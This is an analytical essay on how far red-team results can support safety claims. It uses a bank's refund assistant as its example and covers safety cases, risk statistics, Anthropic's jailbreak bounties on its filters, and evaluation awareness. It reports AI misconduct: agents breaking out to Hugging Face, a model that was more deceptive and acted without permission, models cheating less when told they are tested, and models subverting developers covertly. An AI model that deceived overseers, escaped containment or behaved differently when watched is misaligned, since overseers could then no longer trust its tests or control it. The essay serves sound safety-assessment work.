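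Financial authorities have built schemes around tests that outsiders can rely on. The Bank of England launched CBEST in 2014, and the European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Under both, specialists first study which criminals or hostile states are likely to attack a bank, and how they work. A red team then imitates those attackers against the live systems behind the bank's most important services, while the authority follows the test. Afterwards, the bank plans how to fix the weaknesses the test found.

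A TIBER-EU test has no pass mark. It ends with an attestation that the test followed the framework, so authorities in other countries can accept the test without requiring their own. The attestation shows that a red team attacked the bank under agreed conditions and that the bank had to respond to the findings, but it does not certify that the bank can withstand every attack.

### From evidence to a claim

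An *assurance case* sets out the reasoning that leads from evidence to a claim, so that someone else can check each step. A *safety case* is an assurance case whose claim is about safety. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that such cases come from safety-critical industries. A British defence standard, quoted in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), requires a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The last condition matters to the bank because even an excellent safety case from its supplier for the model as a chatbot would not cover the model with a refund tool.

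The bank would probably have to write its own safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, but it does not cover firms that build products on those models.

The bank would begin with a claim that somebody could prove wrong, for example that a fraud ring with 2,000 accounts cannot get more than $10,000 out of the assistant before the bank stops it. It would then break that claim into smaller ones, each with its own evidence. Engineers can test that the payment software rejects refunds above $100. The red team's records support the claim that its best attack works about once in a hundred attempts. A covert exercise can test whether staff notice a run of odd refunds within a day, and a drill can test whether they can switch off the refund tool immediately.

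The bank must also check that the smaller claims together support the main claim. If the ring sends the best attack once from each account, it can expect about 20 refunds of $90, or $1,800, well within the limit. But nothing stops it from trying ten times from each account on the same day. It would then get about 200 refunds, worth $18,000, and the main claim would fail even though every smaller claim is true. The bank could limit the number of refund requests per account or detect the fraud sooner, and then revise the case. A list of successful attacks would not have exposed this gap, because the red team had already found the attack and the bank had misjudged what it implied.

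### A worked case for misuse safeguards

Clymer and colleagues work through a much more elaborate case for an imaginary developer of an AI assistant. They follow the UK AI Security Institute's principles for evaluating safeguards, which have five steps. A developer states what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence about them, plans how to keep assessing them after release, and then sets out the whole argument.

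The imaginary assistant could help a beginner cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The developer therefore can't use what *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls an *inability safety case*, which argues that a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous. The developer's main claim is instead that the assistant, with its safeguards, adds no more than a set amount of expected harm. The threat model is a person with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spends over two weeks on the attempt.

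Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that represent what an attacker would need to ask. Red-team members then try to get the assistant to answer them. The developer scores each reply from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards. This produces a curve for each tester of requests fulfilled against time spent getting round the safeguards, which shows the developer how much effort an attack takes as well as whether it is possible.

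Some safeguards, such as account bans, need a separate test. If the developer kept banning testers' accounts, the testers would have less time to look for jailbreaks. In the main exercise, the developer instead tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their time score. A different red team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account, which sets the size of the penalty.

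The developer then converts effort into risk, using this formula:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts a year, *D* is the expected damage from a successful attempt, *f(t)* describes how long people are willing to keep trying, and *p(t)* is the chance of success after time *t*. Safeguards change only *p(t)*. Without safeguards, someone who makes *Q* requests a day needs *r/Q* days for *r* requests. With safeguards, the same progress takes *r/Q + E(r)* days, where *E(r)* is the evasion time estimated from the red team's curves. The developer calculates the risk with the guarded assistant and subtracts the risk that would exist if nobody had released it.

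As an invented example, suppose the bank's supplier fears that its model could help beginners write destructive computer viruses. A beginner needs 60 answers and asks for two a day, so the work would take 30 days without safeguards. The red team's results suggest that getting round the safeguards would add 50 days. Of 100 people who start each year, 40 would persist for 30 days but only 5 for 80 days, and one in ten of those who persist succeeds. The safeguards therefore reduce expected successes from 4 a year to 0.5. If 0.3 successes a year would have happened without any assistant, and each success does $50 million of damage, the model with safeguards adds $10 million of expected damage a year, which the supplier can compare with its limit.

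The figure depends heavily on the red team. If a cleverer tester finds a way to cut the 50 days to 5, and 35 people would persist for 35 days, the added damage rises to $160 million a year. Clymer and colleagues therefore treat the team's quality as a separate claim with its own evidence. The developer hires testers who have a record of evading safeguards and hold no shares in the company, pays them large sums when they succeed, and gives them at least the resources and information a beginner would have.

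Other claims in the case have weaker support. In the main exercise, the developer repairs holes after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, but after release it would do so only every 24 hours. More frequent repairs would normally make the safeguards look better than they are, so the case relies on experts' opinion that a beginner gains nothing from more than three answers a day. Expert opinion is also the only evidence that the harmful requests are representative and that the figures in the risk formula are cautious. Clymer and colleagues call the formula a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", so even a precise-looking result doesn't deserve much trust. Still, a sceptical director at the supplier could ask why the experts chose three answers a day, which she couldn't do if they had only told her that the risk was low.

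The case must also hold after release, when many more people will be looking for jailbreaks. The developer keeps the red team working, perhaps through a bug bounty, and promises to correct a dangerous deployment within a month, if necessary by restricting access. Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if a jailbreak suddenly defeated all the safeguards. With their example figures, the risk took three months to pass the limit, so a correction within a month would come soon enough. But they admit such a case is hard to make when an attacker needs only a few requests. The bank has that difficulty, because a fraud ring could empty the refund budget in an evening.

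### An indicator read as a guarantee

A red team's failure to find an attack does not prove that none exists, however good the team is. In a blog post, CSET applies this old point about testing to the way people talk about AI. When a company says it will red-team a model for safety, it means it will try to measure the model's safety, but listeners often take this as a promise that the model will be safe afterwards. CSET warns that red teaming supplies an indicator "often treated as a guarantee" and recommends reading the results as a snapshot of what can happen under particular conditions.

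This objection is decisive against an unqualified claim that a model is safe, but it has less force against a more limited claim. Clymer and colleagues assume that people will find ways round the safeguards and ask how long it will take them. Their case also includes a plan for when somebody defeats the safeguards, so it doesn't rest on the red team alone. The bank's board can reasonably rely on a claim that allows for undiscovered attacks, although how strongly a run of failed attempts supports that claim is a statistical question that is easy to get wrong.

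CSET goes further, saying that current red teaming of language models cannot give concrete assurances or quantify a model's risks. Clymer and colleagues offer a way to quantify those risks, but they illustrate it with an imaginary developer, so they have not shown that a real one could do it well. People can also misread a careful argument, or see only part of it. The supplier's safety case may contain 80 pages of conditions that the bank's customers never see.

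### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

Developers have begun to apply the idea before a model is finished. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Ideally these documents would amount to safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and concedes that AI models will be hard to assess as rigorously as aircraft or nuclear power stations, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

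The proposal followed a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI therefore has to consider a model that breaks out of its training environment, whereas the adversary in Clymer and colleagues' case is a person who misuses a finished assistant.

Red teaming helps mainly with containment. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines that recommend attacking the sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and the systems around them, using versions of the model saved during training. They also recommend red-teaming every service the model could reach, such as a stored copy of web pages. The guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the use of the finished model, so a developer could follow them all and still have no evidence about whether the model should handle a bank's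 refunds.

The guidelines also apply red teaming to the safety case itself. According to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, someone from another team must write a dissent, pointing out any holes in the safety case and giving an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer it. A research head, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If a problem emerges that might invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, a prepared plan for pausing all affected runs takes effect. The dissenter's job resembles that of Israel's Devil's Advocate Unit, but has the advantage that the people criticised must reply.

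In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that the power to stop a run is not confined to one level of management. He thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI followed them. But he doubts that completing the list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he distrusts enumerating risks. His worry is reasonable, since a developer can address every listed risk and still face one that nobody thought to list.

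By November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as part of its process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the live internet, escape their security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. In November, OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors to complement its safety cases. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that one of them, Apollo Research, is to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, or "subvert" them.

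Apollo will examine four claims: that strong evaluations and red teaming do not bring out subversion, that training did not encourage it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The first claim rests on testers looking for subversion and not finding it. If the red team misses it, one of the other investigations may catch it, but they are not fully independent, because a model that hides its intentions well might deceive both the red team and the monitors. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but complains that the assessors have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged.

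### "Security theater"

Feffer and colleagues are harsher, arguing that presenting red teaming as a cure for every possible risk verges on "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. They accept that companies may use red teaming effectively in private, but object to its public use as an answer to every regulatory concern.

They warn that red teaming can become "approval-stamping", where a company offers the fact that it has red-teamed a model as an assurance but gives no details of what the testers found or what it fixed. The testers may be unable to prevent this. An in-house team has conflicting interests and may never recommend blocking a release, while outsiders are freer to recommend it but often have no power to block the release themselves.

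None of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined stopped a release, but OpenAI has since scrapped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Testing can evidently stop a release. But the report attributes the decision to tests of alignment, which is how well a model does what people want, so this case is not evidence that a red team can stop one.

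A safety case is a partial answer to the charge of theatre. In Clymer and colleagues' safety case, the developer commits in advance to withholding any assistant whose estimated risk exceeds the limit, so a bad result has a consequence. Feffer and colleagues ask for something similar in their list of questions for red teams, which includes what level of risk is acceptable and who is in charge of fixing problems. But a safety case can also be theatre if the developer sets a generous limit, consults experts who are likely to agree and writes a long, well-organised document whose conclusion was settled from the start.

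### Should discovery come first?

There is a good argument for keeping discovery as the primary aim. If testers find a way to get an undeserved refund, the bank knows for certain that something is wrong and can start to repair it, whereas people can argue indefinitely about what it means when testers find nothing. Discovery also gives everyone better incentives. A bank that wants to find flaws will hire the most troublesome testers it can afford, but one that needs a claim to go unrefuted until launch has a reason to prefer a gentler team, and its engineers may be as guarded with the testers as they would be with an auditor.

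Clymer and colleagues deal with part of this problem by paying testers for successful attacks. But the developer still chooses the testers, and commercial pressure can lead even an honest developer to choose badly.

Discovery alone, however, gives the bank no principled point at which to stop testing. There will always be another message to try, and the chief risk officer still has to decide about the launch. Majumdar and colleagues' wider questions don't give her enough to decide either, because a group can challenge every assumption in the plan without finding out how hard it is to cheat the assistant.

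It is better to give the two aims to different people. Testers should try to break the system and get credit for breaking it, even when the exercise exists to support a claim. Someone else should judge what the bank can claim, using a full record of what the testers tried, how long they spent and where they failed. The financial tests already work roughly this way, with the red team trying to get in and the authority considering what the test is worth. At the bank, the employee would keep testing the system with invented bereavements, and the chief risk officer would have to explain to the board why three weeks of this testing was enough.

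## How much confidence can red-team results support?

Suppose the bank's engineers repair the weakness that the invented bereavements exposed, and the employee then sends the assistant 300 new messages, none of which gets her an undeserved refund. The board will want to know how often the assistant still fails. Simple arithmetic gives an answer, but it depends on assumptions that a fraudster has good reason to violate.

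### Three hundred clean attempts

Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt gets a refund. If every attempt has the same chance and no attempt affects another, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. A high failure rate makes a clean run unlikely, so a clean run is evidence against high rates. Statisticians usually draw the line at the rate that would produce a clean run only 5 per cent of the time:

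(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. It is approximately 3/n, or about 1 per cent for 300 clean attempts. To bring the bound down to one in 10,000, the employee would need about 30,000 clean attempts. If one of her 300 had succeeded, the bound would be about 1.6 per cent.

The bound means that an assistant with a rate above 1 per cent would have passed this test less than one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95 per cent chance of being below 1 per cent. To work out that chance, the bank would also have to say how likely it thought each possible rate was before the test.

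The calculation also assumes that the employee drew her messages at random from the mix the bank wants to make a claim about, that nobody changed the assistant during the test, that she reported every attempt, and that she recognised every undeserved refund. Independence is probably the hardest condition to meet. If her 300 messages are ten stories, each written in thirty slightly different wordings, she may have closer to ten trials, and ten clean trials are consistent with a failure rate as high as 26 per cent.

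### Small chances add up

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose the true value of *p* for the assistant is 0.5 per cent. The employee would still have a 22 per cent chance of seeing 300 refusals in a row. A fraudster who made 200 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one refund, assuming again that his attempts were independent and equally likely to work, and that the bank did not lock his account. With 2,000 attempts, he would be almost certain to succeed.

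An average success rate of 0.5 per cent can also describe very different assistants. Each of 200 messages might work one time in 200, or one message might work every time and the other 199 never. If the employee sends each message once, she can expect one refund in either case, but in the second case she has found a message that gets a refund whenever anybody sends it. She should therefore repeat any message that works and report the results for each message separately.

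### When the scorer makes mistakes

The bank may use a program to read the assistant's replies, and the program will make mistakes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the relation between the rate a scorer reports and the true rate, α:

reported rate = (share of real failures detected) × α + (share of harmless replies flagged) × (1 − α)

Suppose the program flags 60 replies out of 1,000, or 6 per cent. Staff have checked a sample by hand and estimate that the program detects 90 per cent of real failures and wrongly flags 4 per cent of harmless replies. If α is the true failure rate, then 0.06 = 0.90α + 0.04(1 − α), so α = 0.02/0.86, or about 2.3 per cent. The assistant therefore failed about 23 times. The program caught 21 of these failures, and its other 39 flags were false alarms.

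This correction depends on knowing the program's error rates, and small changes in them alter the result considerably. If the program wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless replies rather than 4, the corrected failure rate falls to 1.2 per cent. If it flags 3 per cent, the corrected rate rises to 3.4 per cent. If staff checked 200 harmless replies by hand and found eight false alarms, they would get the estimate of 4 per cent, but the real false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 8 per cent. At the top of that range the formula gives a negative failure rate, which is impossible. Staff would have to check many more replies to make the correction useful.

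Missed failures weaken a clean result too. If the program catches 90 per cent of failures and flags nothing in 300 attempts, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent. If it catches only half, the bound rises to 2 per cent. No formula can correct for a whole kind of failure that the program misses and the hand-checked sample doesn't contain, such as promises of refunds in Welsh.

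### Attackers choose, learn and share

These calculations assume that a fraudster picks messages at random. A real fraudster will look for kinds of messages the employee never tried, and her 300 refusals are no evidence of whether those would work. He also learns from refusals, so his hundredth attempt may be much more likely to work than his first. If so, the formula for repeated attempts understates his chances.

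The members of a ring also share what they find. At a success rate of 0.5 per cent, 2,000 independent attempts would produce about ten refunds. If one member finds a message that always works and passes it on, 2,000 attempts using that message would produce 2,000 refunds.

Work published in 2025 found that defences which had stopped a fixed set of attacks often failed against attackers who adapted to them. Security specialists would have expected this. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on security for the point that adversaries typically find new ways round defences that used to be effective.

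### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

A bank's employee can't send 30,000 messages by hand, and a popular model may receive billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to forecast the results of a much larger one. They estimate each message's *elicitation probability*, which is how often it would work if someone sent it repeatedly. A plain count of successes treats two messages the same if both fail on the first attempt, even if one would work once in a thousand times and the other once in a billion.

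The forecast depends on the riskiest messages. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and convert each into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of rare floods, suggests that these scores should follow a simple pattern:

score of the riskiest of n messages ≈ c + d × log n

They fit *c* and *d* to the ten points, extend the line to a larger *n*, and convert the score back into a probability.

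To check the method, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most experiments, they computed the probability that the target model would give one particular harmful answer, which takes much less computation than generating thousands of replies. When they used a test of 900 requests to forecast the risk from the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 per cent of cases. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72 per cent of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they encourage a developer to release a model that will fail more often than expected.

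A factor of ten is a wide margin, because a forecast of one in 1,000 could mean one in 100, which might be enough to postpone a launch, or one in 10,000. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller, more realistic experiment, in which they generated replies and searched them for key information. In 75 per cent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the most effective request would work more than half the time.

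Their work also extends the formula for repeated attempts to messages with different chances. If message *i* works with probability *pᵢ*, the chance of at least one failure among *n* messages is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If 100,000 customers each send a message with a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance that at least one customer gets a harmful reply is 63 per cent. A developer who looked only for individual messages that were likely to cause harm would miss this risk.

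The method assumes that test messages and real ones come from the same source. Jones and colleagues say that they studied attackers who did not adapt, and that real attackers may. Their largest forecasts covered three orders of magnitude, but the step from a laboratory test to a popular product can be much larger. A forecast based on ten observations will also vary by chance from sample to sample. The bank could more confidently use the method to forecast mistakes with ordinary customers, from a sample of last month's conversations, than to predict what the fraud ring will do.

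Someone also has to estimate all those small probabilities. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to do this with fewer samples. The researchers steer the model towards harmful replies, which would otherwise be rare, and then correct for the steering. If a reply is 100 times more likely from the steered model than from the original, it counts as one hundredth of a reply. This gives an estimate of the risk from a given message, but the bank still wouldn't know which messages people will send.

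### When success rates can't be compared

Suppose two suppliers offer the bank models that comply with a forbidden request once in 100 attempts. One supplier sends each request once and reports an attack success rate of 1 per cent. The other sends each request 100 times, counts it as a success if any attempt works, and reports 63 per cent. The bank could reject the second model as more dangerous, even though the two are equally safe.

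Chouldechova and colleagues found published studies that compared attack success rates measured in different ways. In one study, a new attack method had a success rate of 89 per cent, against 31 per cent for an established method on the same model. But the new method could use the best of 392 replies to each request, while the old one got a single reply. A request with a 1 per cent chance of success per reply has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 replies. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

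They also sent ordinary harmful requests, with no special technique, 50 times each to a version of Meta's Llama 2 with its randomness turned up. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one reply counted as a successful attack. The best of 17 elaborate techniques in an earlier comparison had scored 88 per cent on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the gap could be somewhat larger or smaller, but much of the apparent power of the elaborate techniques may have come from repeated attempts.

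Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, which they call *conceptual coherence*, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity. To meet the first condition, a study has to specify what counts as success, which harmful goals its requests represent, and what resources the attacker has. The researchers found that studies often define the rate ambiguously and that published code often omits the calculation.

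Even a precisely defined rate can be a poor measurement. One set of 160 requests was supposed to break AI companies' rules, but models answered between 31 and 52 per cent of them without any attack, partly because many were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests on political activities. Seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable.

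Scorer error is a bigger problem when it differs between systems. In an example from the same paper, two systems both fail on half of all requests, and a judge correctly scores 80 per cent of the replies from each. The measured failure rates are nevertheless 60 per cent for one system and 46 per cent for the other, because the judge raises more false alarms about the first and misses more failures in the second. The judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this problem, so researchers need to check false alarms and missed failures separately for every system and attack method.

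Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming that only aims to show that a failure is possible. Using the rates to choose a supplier is where the bank runs into problems. It would do better to test both models itself, with the same requests, the same number of attempts and a scorer it has checked on both.

### Anthropic invites people to break its filters

Two tests by Anthropic show how much the result of a serious exercise can depend on its conditions. Both tested *Constitutional Classifiers*, filters that screen what users send to a model and what it replies. Anthropic trained the filters on examples that a language model wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. They are meant to stop a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a field. Such a strategy would be particularly useful to a beginner, who needs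 help with many steps and can't tell good advice from bad.

For the invited test in 2024, Anthropic chose 405 people from 800 applicants, including academics, experienced red teamers and keen newcomers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 messages and encountered the filters at least three times. Participants tried to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as the same model would give without safeguards.

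The testers submitted 113 reports over two months, and no report succeeded on all ten questions. Nine reports answered more than six questions at the half-detail standard. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model would give, no report answered more than five. They estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They based the estimate on usage logs calibrated with the testers' own accounts of their hours, so it may be too high.

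This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic to Anthropic's chatbot. A filter that strict would have been useless in a product, and much of its strength may have come from blocking nearly everything suspicious. The most successful testers mainly exploited the grading, for instance by producing long answers that happened to contain enough of the expected details. Anthropic traced one apparent universal jailbreak to a programming error that let some text through after the filter had flagged it. The company did not count this as a failure of the filter, but an attacker would still have got the text.

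From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to find a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post that the company updated with the results, reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. This test used eight questions, all about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak, that another was a borderline case, and that the other two didn't meet its definition, though they too had obtained detailed answers to every question. The four participants shared $55,000 in prize money.

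The public result is compatible with the invited one. If universal jailbreaks turn up at a constant rate per hour of effort, which is a generous assumption, the rule that turned 300 refusals into an upper bound of three in 300 also turns 4,720 hours without a discovery into an upper bound of three in 4,720 hours. At that rate, the public test would be expected to produce two or three universal jailbreaks, and it produced one. The invited result was therefore not proof that no such jailbreak existed.

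The tests also differed in too many ways to say which change mattered. The questions were different, the filters in the public test were probably less strict, and hundreds of new people brought new ideas. Anthropic points out that the public also got quicker feedback, because an automatic grader told them whether an answer was good enough. A real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. The company also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could have investigated persistent users and repaired weaknesses as it found them. The grader refused to mark about 1 per cent of submissions, and 10 per cent for one question, although Anthropic says a second run would have changed only 0.26 per cent of all outcomes.

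The headline result also depended on the success criterion. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI on his weblog, was disappointed that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. By that measure, the invited test found many gaps, since more than 30 reports included an answer to the easiest question that met the half-detail standard. Sharma and colleagues can reply that a beginner with a few partial answers is still a long way from a weapon. This defence is good when a project involves many difficult steps, but weak when a single answer is enough to do harm. The bank, for example, would lose money from a message that worked on only one kind of refund.

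### What the later versions showed

Anthropic kept testing and redesigning the filters. Cunningham and colleagues report results for four designs, tested on eight target questions. They count a *high-risk vulnerability* when one attack gets answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
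|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for messages and replies, as in 2025 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
| Cheap filter first, stronger one for suspicious chats | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | None by bounty hunters |
| Final design, which also reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | None |

In the first row, more testing found four attacks that got answers to every question, against a type of defence that had survived thousands of hours in the invited test. The testers reported an average of 27 hours' work. The filters they attacked weren't identical to the prototype and refused far less ordinary traffic, so the rows can't show how long the prototype would have lasted.

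The third row is a clearer warning. The bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak for this design in 569,000 attempts, but experts working outside the bounty programme found one in the same system, with considerable effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues report this in a footnote, though it is probably more informative about clean results than anything in their abstract.

Testers attacked the final design for an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the design would have refused only 0.05 per cent of requests, so refusing almost everything can't explain this result. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the design had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities of any technique the company has evaluated.

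That is true of the observed rates, but one discovery is very little evidence. Testers found 14 vulnerabilities in 893,000 attempts across the two designs. If the final design were no better than the one in the first row, one or none of the 14 would fall among its 198,000 attempts about 15 per cent of the time. Even this figure assumes that the attempts are independent, although a single tester may send thousands of related messages. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payments between some of the tests. There are good engineering reasons to think that the final design is stronger, but the difference in counts is only modest evidence for it.

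### Does the model know it is being tested?

Everything so far assumes that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use. But a model may recognize that it is in a test from details such as a customer called Test User 14 who has a balance of exactly $1,000 and has never bought anything. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*.

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published experiments on whether this recognition changes what a model does. They edited the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn explains in his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that the model behaved covertly more often when they removed passages in which it suspected a test, and less often when they inserted such passages. The recognition therefore caused part of the good behaviour. Hobbhahn doesn't know why it didn't account for all of it, and suggests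 that some of the recognition may remain after the visible words are deleted. The forum overview *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that, after training meant to stop them from scheming, two OpenAI models also mentioned more often that they were being tested.

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two of Anthropic's models. When asked afterwards whether a conversation had been a test, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent of tests, while its predecessor, Opus 4.5, identified only 12.5 per cent. But Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being tested in 2.3 per cent of cases, down from 11 per cent for Opus 4.5. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, gives the same figures for spontaneous mentions but detection rates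 of 80 and 72 per cent, perhaps because he is quoting a different measure. On either set of figures, a developer who counted only spontaneous mentions would have concluded that awareness was falling when it was rising.

Donnelly and colleagues then looked for signs inside a model that it had recognized a test without saying so. They trained an open model to add a special symbol to its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, and not to mention this in its reasoning. The symbol gave them a label to check other methods against. They tried three families of techniques for reading the model's internal activity, and none recovered the label reliably, even though the model relied on fairly obvious clues. For now, testers can't use a model's internal activity to confirm that it mistook a test for real use.

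Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published in November 2026. They compared how often six models heeded warnings in a test and in similar situations from real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Models that correctly guessed the test's purpose succeeded 61 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, which gave them a reason to ignore the warning. The test and real cases matched only approximately, but the results suggest that developers can't assume a model always behaves better in tests than in real use.

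Another experiment that month supported the usual worry. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, telling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The model's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent. The same line made little difference to the previous version, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days and used only one task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

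Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that evaluation awareness in Chinese models rose within months from near zero to close to American levels. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic has acknowledged its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. Apollo Research (2026) expects evaluation awareness to become harder to detect, because more capable models should be better at concealing it.

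How much this matters depends on what the red team is looking for. O'Brien thinks awareness matters much less in security tests, which usually examine how well a system withstands attack rather than how it presents itself. If a tester gets detailed instructions for a weapon past Anthropic's filters, the filters have failed whether or not the model suspected a test. A clean result is easier to doubt, especially if the red team was looking for deceit or unauthorised action by the model itself. The bank can reduce this doubt, but not remove it, by giving its test accounts realistic histories and comparing how the assistant behaves there and with real customers.

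### What a clean result does support

A clean result is evidence about attackers who resemble the testers. If skilled people with a month, a good idea of how the assistant works and a large reward for success can't get a refund, an annoyed customer with a free evening probably can't either. The inference weakens as attackers become more capable, and a clean result provides very little assurance against a criminal ring with more people, more time and better tools than the red team.

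The inference is also stronger if the testers have shown they can find a known weakness. The bank could give the same people the old version of the assistant without telling them which version it was. If they found the bereavement weakness in a day and then found nothing in the repaired version in three weeks, their failure to find anything would be much more informative.

A clean result can also support a numerical claim if the testers drew their attempts from a known mix and the bank limits its claim to that mix. The 300 refusals the employee received justify saying that messages of the kinds she tried succeed less than about 1 per cent of the time, or 1.1 per cent if a program that misses a tenth of failures scored the replies. In an assurance case, this would be one piece of evidence about the version of the assistant she tested.

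The chief risk officer could therefore tell the board that an ordinary customer is unlikely to cheat the assistant, and that the methods the team tried rarely work, if at all. She would need another firm limit in the payment software, such as a $5,000 daily cap on the assistant's total payouts, before she could say that the fraud ring will fail.

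## What is tested at the model, application and post-release stages?

The chief risk officer's evidence came from her red team's attacks on the finished assistant shortly before the launch. The supplier had tested the model months earlier, without a refund tool. After the launch, customers will keep finding new ways to use the assistant for as long as the bank runs it. Testers can easily miss a weakness at one stage that would be obvious at another.

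### The model on its own

Most testers at the model stage work for the developer, which may also bring in outside experts on subjects such as biology. Testers may be able to do things that customers rarely can, such as read the training data, compare versions of the model saved during training, switch off safeguards and examine the model's internal activity.

Each test result applies only to the model version tested. Suppose the bank's supplier attacks an early version in May, and the model refuses to forge a bank statement even when the user calls it a film prop. The supplier then trains the model to be more helpful to scriptwriters. In July, the same request produces a convincing statement. The supplier would miss this change if it relied on the May result.

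Testing a model with and without its safeguards helps explain a low failure rate. If the July model produces usable forgeries for 80 of 100 requests without safeguards and for 5 with them, the safeguards are clearly preventing most of the forgeries, and the supplier knows what to expect if somebody disables them. If the model produces only 6 without safeguards, the 5 mostly reflect a lack of skill, which a more capable version might overcome. OpenAI ran a more demanding test of this kind when it retrained gpt-oss before releasing it.

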